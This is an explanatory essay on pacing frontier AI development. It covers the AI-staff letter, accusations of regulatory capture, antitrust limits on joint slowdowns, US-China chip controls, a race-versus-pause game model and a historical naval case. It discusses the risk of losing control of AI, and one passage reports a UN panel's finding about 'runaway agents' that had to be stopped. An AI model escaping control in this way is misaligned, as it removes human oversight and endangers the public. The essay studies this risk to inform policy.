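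On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also says that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

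The letter began with 1,134 signatures and later reached 1,386. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the signatories aren't asking anyone to slow down now. They want governments to have the option later, and OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed that request.

Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed it, so employees were not simply opposing their managers. Many employees own shares in their companies, so a slowdown at their company alone could cost them money. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce that cost. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that going slower would give people much-needed time but that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thought such measures would work only if international and warned that a bad version could make things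 worse. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, wrote that society might not be ready for AI's rate of progress. Zhao signed even though Zuckerberg didn't endorse Amodei's call, which suggests that a company's scientists and its chief executive can disagree.

**Workers and rights-holders.** People whose jobs AI threatens would have longer to retrain or negotiate if frontier development slowed, but when they have had bargaining power, they have usually asked for limits on how employers use AI. Hollywood's writers struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract under which studios can't treat AI-generated text as a writer's work. Such a contract protects writers however good the models become, whereas slower development wouldn't stop a studio from replacing them with a model that already exists.

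Authors and publishers have mostly asked for payment and control over their work. Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books, for example, didn't stop the company from training new models. A licensing requirement could slow developers by making data more expensive, but it could also lead rights-holders to want more training, since each new model would bring them another licensing fee.

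**Insurers** can cope with frequent accidents if they happen independently, because premiums from many customers cover the few who have claims. But a faulty AI model could cause thousands of claims on the same day. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from some policies. Excluding the risk is easier for an insurer than persuading developers to slow down, but if developers and their customers couldn't get insurance, they might become more cautious anyway.

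**Voters.** In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The survey didn't tell people what they would give up, so the figure probably overstates support for any particular limit. In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The poll covered both subjects in one question, so some of those voters may have been worried about electricity bills and have no opinion about recursive self-improvement.

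The public has the strongest reason to prefer a common rule to one company's restraint. People outside the industry would suffer from a catastrophe whichever company caused it, and they gain nothing when one developer beats another by a few weeks. But a common rule would make them wait longer for the medical and economic benefits of better AI, and someone who is seriously ill may think the rule isn't worth the delay.

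### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when companies shape the rules of their industry to serve themselves. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance behind bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that the bootleggers also wanted.

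The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in 2023. His bootleggers were chief executives who would earn more if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software. The following year, he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, wrote that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to small technology companies. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes the same accusation against Amodei, but casts him as both preacher and bootlegger.

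Il Foglio also accuses Amodei of *raising rivals' costs*, which means supporting a requirement that hurts competitors more than oneself. Suppose outside evaluators cost every developer $100 million a year. That would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $200 million. The large company might support the requirement even if evaluators found nothing, because the expense could drive the small one out of business.

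Anthropic had already committed to using evaluators when it asked governments to require them at other companies. Il Foglio argues that such a constraint becomes an advantage only if the state extends it to competitors. But if competitors then have the same costs as Anthropic, the law mostly removes a disadvantage. Anthropic would gain an advantage only if it could comply more cheaply than its competitors or if their customers left them.

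David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, has made the charge most persistently. In 2025 he accused Anthropic of pursuing a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture based on fear-mongering, according to UA.News. In August 2026 he said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation (*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). In September, according to Clubic, Sacks called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and said their request for an antitrust exemption was a pretext for a cartel.

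Critics of the AI industry have similar suspicions. The writer Cory Doctorow, who campaigns against technology monopolies, argued in 2023 that warnings about superintelligence help advertise AI by exaggerating its power. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says Amodei is right about the dangers of commercial pressure but can't be relied on to resist it. He points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut.

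The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that capture works this way. According to UA.News's summary of his reply, real capture develops over years and mostly in private, while people are debating AI regulation in public and tend to distrust the industry. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic can simply dictate a law. It is less reassuring about the detailed rules, which officials write later, when few people outside the industry are still paying attention.

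Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to support rules that burden the leaders and spare smaller companies. California's AI safety law, SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts developers with revenue below $500 million. He adds that the more rigorous government tests Anthropic has advocated would apply to frontier models, which would help companies competing with the developers of those models.

### How to recognise a self-serving rule

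A company can profit from a good rule. DuPont had substitutes to sell when it supported limits on chemicals that destroyed the ozone layer, and the limits still protected the ozone layer. Opponents of AI rules have interests too. Nvidia sells chips, Andreessen and Horowitz invest in start-ups, and Meta would prefer not to delay its AI development. If a financial interest were enough to discredit an argument, hardly anyone in the industry could take part in the debate. Such an interest is a better reason to check a proposal for provisions that help its supporters without making anyone safer than to dismiss it.

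Anthropic's lobbying may not match Amodei's description of who would have to comply. After his November essay, Sacks claimed that the company's lobbyists wanted a federal law to cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports that today's frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. Sacks says the lower figure would cover as many small companies as possible, presumably including a start-up that only adapted someone else's open-weight model.

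A low threshold needn't have that effect. The European Union also uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models that might pose systemic risks, but under its guidelines a company that modifies such a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original. An American law could do the same and also exempt companies with little revenue. If Anthropic is asking for 10²⁵ without such exemptions, Sacks has a strong case, because the rule would cover companies that can't affect the frontier.

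**Which other laws would disappear.** A large company might accept a weak federal law if it cancelled stricter state laws and protected the company from lawsuits. EconoTimes suggests that a voluntary slowdown could similarly help delay the Sanders and Casar bill. In his November essay, however, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from liability. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both points.

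Anthropic's record is less clear-cut than the essay. A draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. One of its senior lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including its provisions on federal rules overriding state laws, UA.News reports. The final text of any bill will be better evidence of what Anthropic wants than the leaked draft or the essay.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* criticizes the personal and financial ties between Anthropic and its evaluators. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. These ties don't show that either evaluator has been lenient, and METR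 has published weaknesses it found at AI companies. But Accenture has an obvious financial reason to keep Anthropic happy. Congress could avoid the problem by having a public agency choose the evaluators and pay them with a levy on all large developers.

Hassabis has proposed a self-regulatory body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Nadella praised the idea. An industry body could hire experts faster than a government department. It would also give the largest companies a say in when a competitor's model was safe enough to sell, so the public would need to know who voted and why.

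Amodei's waiting period would most hold back a company that had just built a much better model, as one would expect of a sincere attempt to slow the frontier. A rule that let existing models stay on sale untested but required newcomers to prove theirs safe would protect the leaders and do nothing about today's risks. An annual paperwork requirement for every developer could have much the same effect.

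By these standards, Amodei's published outline doesn't look much like capture. But it leaves out the threshold, the definition of "near the frontier" and the choice of evaluators, and a company could most easily hide an advantage in those details.

### Why can't the companies simply agree to slow down?

American antitrust law treats an agreement among competitors to produce less as one of the most serious violations. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of them under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal *per se*, or in themselves, whatever the companies' reasons.

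Felstead thinks a formal pause could fall into the per se category, because competitors would be promising each other not to develop or release products. Even under the rule of reason, courts might not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The court called the argument an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public.

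The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until someone finds a fix. There is little legal risk if each company makes its own decision under public pressure, because there is no agreement, but the risk is high if the companies sign a contract with one another. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt its competitors' work.

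This complicates the voluntary pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, which depends on companies seeing each other's progress and retaliating against any that cheat. Real companies would need notifications, inspections and penalties to do the same, and a plaintiff could use all of these as evidence of an illegal agreement. A winning plaintiff could collect three times the damages.

Some lawyers see more room for companies to cooperate under antitrust law. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output, Clubic reports. He thinks the law protects it as a restriction that supports a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the companies made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasised common safety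 procedures, with later releases as a consequence. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* advises that a court would view companies more favourably if they shared safety research and set their own timetables.

Clubic also describes a European case that explains why regulators are wary. Carmakers began with legitimate cooperation on technology for cleaning exhaust fumes, then agreed not to clean them any better than the law required. This let them avoid competing on a safer product, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars.

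Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination would need the government to mediate or to waive antitrust restrictions. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes his request as a narrow waiver for safety measures. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. These requests are very different, because a narrow waiver might let companies compare test results and delay one dangerous model, while a broad exemption might let them privately agree on the pace of the whole industry.

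Some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Few antitrust officials support the idea. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet any frontier company with a specific concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse.

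The officials are probably right about companies sharing test results or warning each other of attacks. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department told companies that they could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats, and a similar statement could cover dangerous behaviour in AI models. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver implies. But Mondaq warns that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which pacing requires.

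Companies also lack general guidance on collaborating with competitors. The agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026. They hadn't issued one when aicentral wrote about the issue, though the Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection.

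New England Public Media reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so delayed improvements to paid subscriptions. The consumers will have to show that an agreement existed. Several chief executives publicly supported the same idea, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's evaluators, but neither fact proves that the companies promised one another to slow down. They paused on different dates and for different reasons, which looks more like individual decisions. Even a weak lawsuit can make a company's lawyers wary of further joint meetings.

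Felstead points out that a law requiring developers to slow down would avoid most of this, because a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with its competitors. The companies can also lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court decided in 1961 that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid joint lobbying, even by companies that hope to hurt a competitor. So Amodei and Altman may jointly ask Congress to require a slowdown that they might not legally be able to agree on between themselves.

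By late November, Congress hadn't passed a rule to slow every AI developer. Tam, in *United States*, describes bipartisan proposals for mandatory audits, testing before release, and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law. California already requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of these requirements limits how fast a company may improve its models.

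## Which governments have reason to slow, and which to race?

A government may want AI development to slow everywhere, or only in a rival country. If the United States is six months ahead of China and holds Chinese developers back by another six months, it doubles its lead, but the frontier advances as fast as before. A country that is behind, however, can't hold back the leader without also delaying the frontier.

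China could try to slow frontier AI development through trade. It has suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026 and that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against new American chip restrictions. If a ban made chips scarcer in America, a trade dispute could slow development even if nobody was trying to make AI safer. The effect would probably take a long time, because manufacturers hold stocks and would look for other suppliers.

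### Do chip controls slow AI, or only China?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called this access the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up.

Chinese companies got around the restrictions by renting chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. They also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,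 though American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November.

At a realistic efficiency, 750 H100s would take about a century to perform the 10²⁷ operations needed to train one of today's frontier models. They could train a model like DeepSeek's V3, from late 2024, in about five months. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough foreign chips for useful experiments, but to train a frontier model it needs chips in China or a way around the rule.

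The controls have made work harder for Chinese developers. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that bans on chip shipments were the problem and money never had been. He also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. DeepSeek later postponed a model because it couldn't train it on Huawei's chips. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would provide 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

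Some Chinese developers have less money than DeepSeek, though. Brookings attributes the shortage of computing power partly to limited capital, especially at start-ups. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years. Anthropic's computing agreements may be worth nearly ten times as much, although many run for years.

There is much less evidence that the controls have lengthened China's lag. Chinese models have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap in 2026 may be closer to four. Anthropic blames smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation because it wants tighter controls, but American officials evidently see these workarounds as serious too. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*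 (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, diverted Nvidia chips to China.

Nobody can observe how close Chinese developers would be to the Americans without the controls. They might have caught up by now. Comparing models also misses some of the harm from the controls, because a company with few chips can build a strong model and then struggle to serve it to many customers.

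Even export controls that worked perfectly wouldn't directly delay the frontier, since no Chinese model has reached it. They might speed it up slightly by leaving more of a limited supply of chips for American developers, or slow it slightly by reducing Chinese competition and the revenue that pays for chip research.

The controls could do more to slow the field if the United States also restrained its own companies. Those companies can delay the frontier only for as long as China lags behind them. If the controls lengthened that lag from four months to a year, American companies could delay the frontier by up to a year, but only if they chose to or the government required it.

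### When would a frontrunner and a laggard both pause?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two self-interested states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and a later call to prohibit superintelligence.

In the model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so if it wins, its superintelligence is safe. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, which ruins both. Four other quantities affect the choice:

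- Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability.
- *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*.
- *C* is the cost of losing control. If *C* is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% when the states are level. Skipping precautions improves a state's odds as much as gaining 0.15 of capability. So when σ is 0.1, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses wins 82% of the time.

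Take *W* = 1, so that losing is worth nothing. If both level states pause, each can expect 0.5. A state that breaks the pause can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 if *C* is above about 1.6. In that case, both states can keep to a pause out of self-interest if each expects the other to do the same. If a state expects its rival to race, pausing gives it just an 18% chance of winning, and it will pause only if *C* is above 8.9.

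The table uses Roussel and colleagues' formulas to show how the outcome depends on *C*, again with *W* = 1.

| Lead (Δ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race | Only the frontrunner pauses | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | Below 1.6 | – | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0 | 0.2 | Below 0.8 | – | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | – | Above 3.6 |
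| 0.2 | 0.2 | Below 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.6 | – | Above 1.6 |

Greater uncertainty makes a pause easier because a state gains less by racing. When uncertainty (σ) doubles, a state that races against an equally capable, pausing rival wins 68% of the time instead of 82%, so it has less reason to accept a 15% chance of disaster.

A lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. With a lead of 0.2 and the lower uncertainty, the frontrunner wins 88% of the time if both pause, and the laggard wins 12%. The laggard's chance rises to 38% if it races while the frontrunner pauses. It joins the pause only if *C* is above 3.6, or above 2.2 if *W* falls to 0.7 and losing is less painful. Chip controls that widened the American lead could therefore make a pause safer for the United States and less attractive to China. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would raise the laggard's threshold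 only slightly, to 4.1, but would reduce its chance of overtaking a frontrunner that had paused to 8%.

### How far to trust the model

In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, σ measures how much luck affects who wins, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%. They describe σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, but that doubt would make both the prize and the catastrophe less likely and leave the states' preferences unchanged. The case for pausing under uncertainty therefore depends on not knowing who would win.

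The results also depend heavily on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which researchers' answers vary widely. In an even race with σ at 0.1, a mutual pause requires *C* to be at least 2.9 if the risk is 5%, and at least 0.6 if it is 30%. The model also assumes a link between the size of the risk and the speed a state gains by taking it, but nobody has measured whether real precautions work that way.

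A pause also requires the two governments to agree about the danger, because one sceptical government is enough to prevent it, even if the other is quite worried. If two level states had different values of *C*, say 3 and 1, the second would race. The first would expect this and race too, because 3 is well below 8.9.

In the model, each state chooses only once, so it can't respond when its rival breaks a pause, and there are no inspectors. The race also ends with the first superintelligence, though in reality the loser might build its own. Even if both states pause, one still wins the race, though it proceeds more carefully. A real ban would have no winner, so it would probably appeal more to a laggard that expected to lose and less to a confident frontrunner.

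Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order and the network of government AI safety institutes. But Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the model depends on how leaders see the danger, which polls of the public don't measure.

### The United States

The United States is ahead, so it could pause at less risk than China could, but President Trump opposes slowing down. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that AI, which he calls superintelligence or SI, was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he also said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI". HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue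 Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that in September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In the model's terms, he values winning highly and gives little weight to the danger of losing control.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is consistent with this. Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. If an auditor found a problem, a company might decide to wait, but it could also carry on without breaking any law.

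Congress may become more willing to act on AI. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the party to start with a pause on advanced AI development, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence. Greg Casar, who already has a bill to do much of this, publicly agreed. Voters in both parties are also concerned. In an exit poll, 39% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

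But most bills will need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that the new Congress will begin with hearings and document requests, and that bills on children's online safety and chip exports are the most likely to pass. Congress might restrict chip exports before the new members arrive in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). For now, Congress is more likely to slow AI development in China than at the frontier companies.

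Voters could have a more immediate effect. In November they passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. AI development depends on data centres, but companies can build them elsewhere, so local restrictions probably move more construction than they prevent.

### China

China trails the leaders in AI, so it would gain more from a rule that bound only them than from a freeze on everyone. Its government has endorsed neither. The foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering, and in July Xi said AI development shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran. He has offered developing countries help with AI and promoted open-source models. Both would spread the technology and could win China influence.

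Chinese policy emphasises using AI. Brookings describes an "AI Plus" programme to bring it into manufacturing, health care, research and government services. A country that mainly wanted to use existing models would lose relatively little if frontier development slowed. But some Chinese companies want to build more advanced AI. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan for reaching superintelligence shortly after the 2025 call to prohibit it.

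China also regulates AI services more strictly than the American federal government does. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the services could influence public opinion. The rules can delay a release, but they exempt models that aren't offered to the public, so they don't stop a company from training a more powerful model or using one for its own research.

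**The dialogue with Washington.** Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold talks on superintelligence and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expects the two countries to share good practices for testing models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

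None of this limits the pace of development, and even the warning channel needs a lot of work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be near the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

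Chip controls also complicate the talks. The Commerce Department issued its November rule as Trump was setting off for China. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop the "spiral" of export controls. Chinese officials may therefore value the dialogue partly as a way to get better access to chips.

### Countries without a frontier developer

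Most countries share the risk of a catastrophe but have no company that could win the race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state with no chance of winning would always prefer the others to pause, because it gets the same benefits from a safe winner with no added risk. However, the model leaves out what countries lose by waiting. A poor country that wants better medicine or cheap software might prefer faster progress. It might also worry more about access to AI than about how fast it develops, and Xi's offers appeal to that concern.

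Some of these countries could slow the field if they acted together. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory they need. If their governments restricted supplies to everyone, computing power would grow more slowly in both America and China, which would gradually slow the development of the most advanced AI. Campaigners have proposed that middle powers agree not to build superintelligence themselves and put joint economic pressure on any country that tries.

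The suppliers depend heavily on the United States, which could retaliate if they used their power against American developers. Taiwan and South Korea rely on it for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American components. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, but they did so to support American policy towards China. Acting against American developers would take much more political courage.

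The European Union can set conditions for selling AI in its large market. Its AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. But a company can keep a model out of Europe and still use it to build the next one, so these conditions give the EU more influence over the release of models than over the development of the most advanced ones.

Countries that host data centres can find out who is using them. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Disclosure wouldn't slow anyone by itself, but an international agreement to limit training would need similar information.

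Other efforts aim mainly to warn and prepare. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a scientific panel, established by the UN General Assembly, that concluded in September that stopping OpenAI's runaway agents gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems. That month, a council that included Yoshua Bengio and the former European commissioner Margrethe Vestager made resilience to AI crises one of five urgent objectives for Europe. A country can pursue resilience without permission from the US or China, so this goal is realistic, but it doesn't give the country more time.

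### Would slowing down help an authoritarian rival?

The most serious objection to American restraint is that the United States could give up its lead without making anyone safer. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If American companies stopped for a year, Chinese companies might reach the dangerous capabilities first, with less outside scrutiny. The risk of losing control of AI would remain, and the Chinese government might gain powerful tools for surveillance, repression and war.

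Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. Recursive self-improvement makes this argument stronger, because it could allow a small lead to keep growing.

Critics question how much the lead is worth. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. Factories, energy, alliances and minerals matter too. If AI became powerful enough to make these irrelevant, he asks why anyone should assume the American government would still control it. This is a good reply to the idea that being a few months ahead decides everything, but it is less convincing if one country's models can quickly disable another's computer networks, because even a short lead could then allow a country to do great harm.

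The United States could slow down without falling behind, as long as the delay was shorter than its lead. Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing could provide time without giving up the American lead. But the lead he describes is too short to allow the year or two he hopes to gain, unless China also slows down or the lead grows.

If chip shortages held Chinese developers to two-thirds of today's American pace, American developers could slow to the same pace and keep their lead. Reaching what now takes two years would then take three, a delay of one year. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that China is that slow. If it were, its lag would have been growing by about four months a year, but the measured lag has been stable or shrinking. American restraint would leave Chinese developers with less to copy. Better protection against theft would also help, since a lead is of little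 use if a rival can steal the model.

Rival governments could both slow down without losing ground to each other if inspectors could show each side that the other was keeping to an agreed limit. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites from the late 1980s. Large AI data centres are hard to hide, because they use enormous amounts of electricity and thousands of specialised chips. It would be much harder to tell what the chips were doing, or whether a small team had found a more efficient way to train a model.

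The smuggling cases are discouraging because the United States has struggled to track even chips made by its own companies. An agreement could require China to declare its chips and admit inspectors, which export controls can't do. But neither government has offered such access, and Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei considers the more ambitious kinds of global agreement unlikely.

China's government depends on tight political control, so it has good reason to fear a system it can't control. According to Chinese state media, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control. China's government can also restrain its companies quickly. In November 2020 it stopped the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin.

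Statements about human control are easy to make, though, and China hasn't announced any limit on training. In Roussel and colleagues' model, being behind also makes China less likely to pause, so a Chinese government as frightened as the American one might still race.

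## What happened when other technologies were held back?

Governments, companies and scientists have held back promising technologies many times, with very different results. AT&T owned most American telephone lines and kept answering machines off them. Kodak was reluctant to sell a digital camera, but other companies were still free to build one. In each case it matters who held back, what they stood to gain or lose, and whether their rivals did the same. It also matters whether the technology arrived later or one party ended up with less of it.

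### Britain waits for a French ironclad

In the 1850s Britain had the world's largest navy, so it had the most to lose if a new kind of warship made the old ones useless. Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for designing the navy's ships, wrote that Britain shouldn't adopt any important change that would require a new class of costly vessels until foreign powers forced it to, at which point matching them would become an "absolute necessity". *The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011) describes the government's golden rule as "to follow and overtake rather than to initiate".

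Walker was responding to the *Gloire*, which France began building in 1858. It had a steam engine, guns that fired explosive shells, and 4½ inches of iron armour over a wooden hull. Its designer promised that a single ironclad among wooden ships would be like a lion among sheep. Britain ordered its own ironclad, the *Warrior*, in May 1859. The *Gloire* had its trials in mid-1860 and the *Warrior* entered service in the summer of 1861, so Britain was about a year behind. But the *Warrior* was nearly twice as large, carried heavier guns and had an all-iron hull.

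Britain could let France order the first seagoing ironclads because it had the industry to catch up. Lambert writes in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865* that Britain deliberately let the French "make the running", knowing it could outbuild them if necessary. By March 1858, when France placed the order, Britain had a design for a seagoing ironclad too but didn't want to start an arms race.

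They had also kept up with the technology. In *The Navy's Industrial Revolution*, Brown rejects the usual picture of the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, as reactionary. The Admiralty built its first steamship in 1821 and ran 28 trials of different propellers on one ship in 1844. It also ordered five large iron frigates in the 1840s, but gave up on them as warships after test shots broke the iron into lethal splinters. In 1986 an engineer tested iron from the *Warrior* and found that it turned brittle below a temperature somewhere between 10 and 20°C. This likely explains the splinters, because the navy had fired its test shots in December, whereas earlier iron ships had fought in warm seas. The navy gave up on the frigates mainly because of this technical problem, though someone who knew only the dates might mistake the decision for deliberate restraint.

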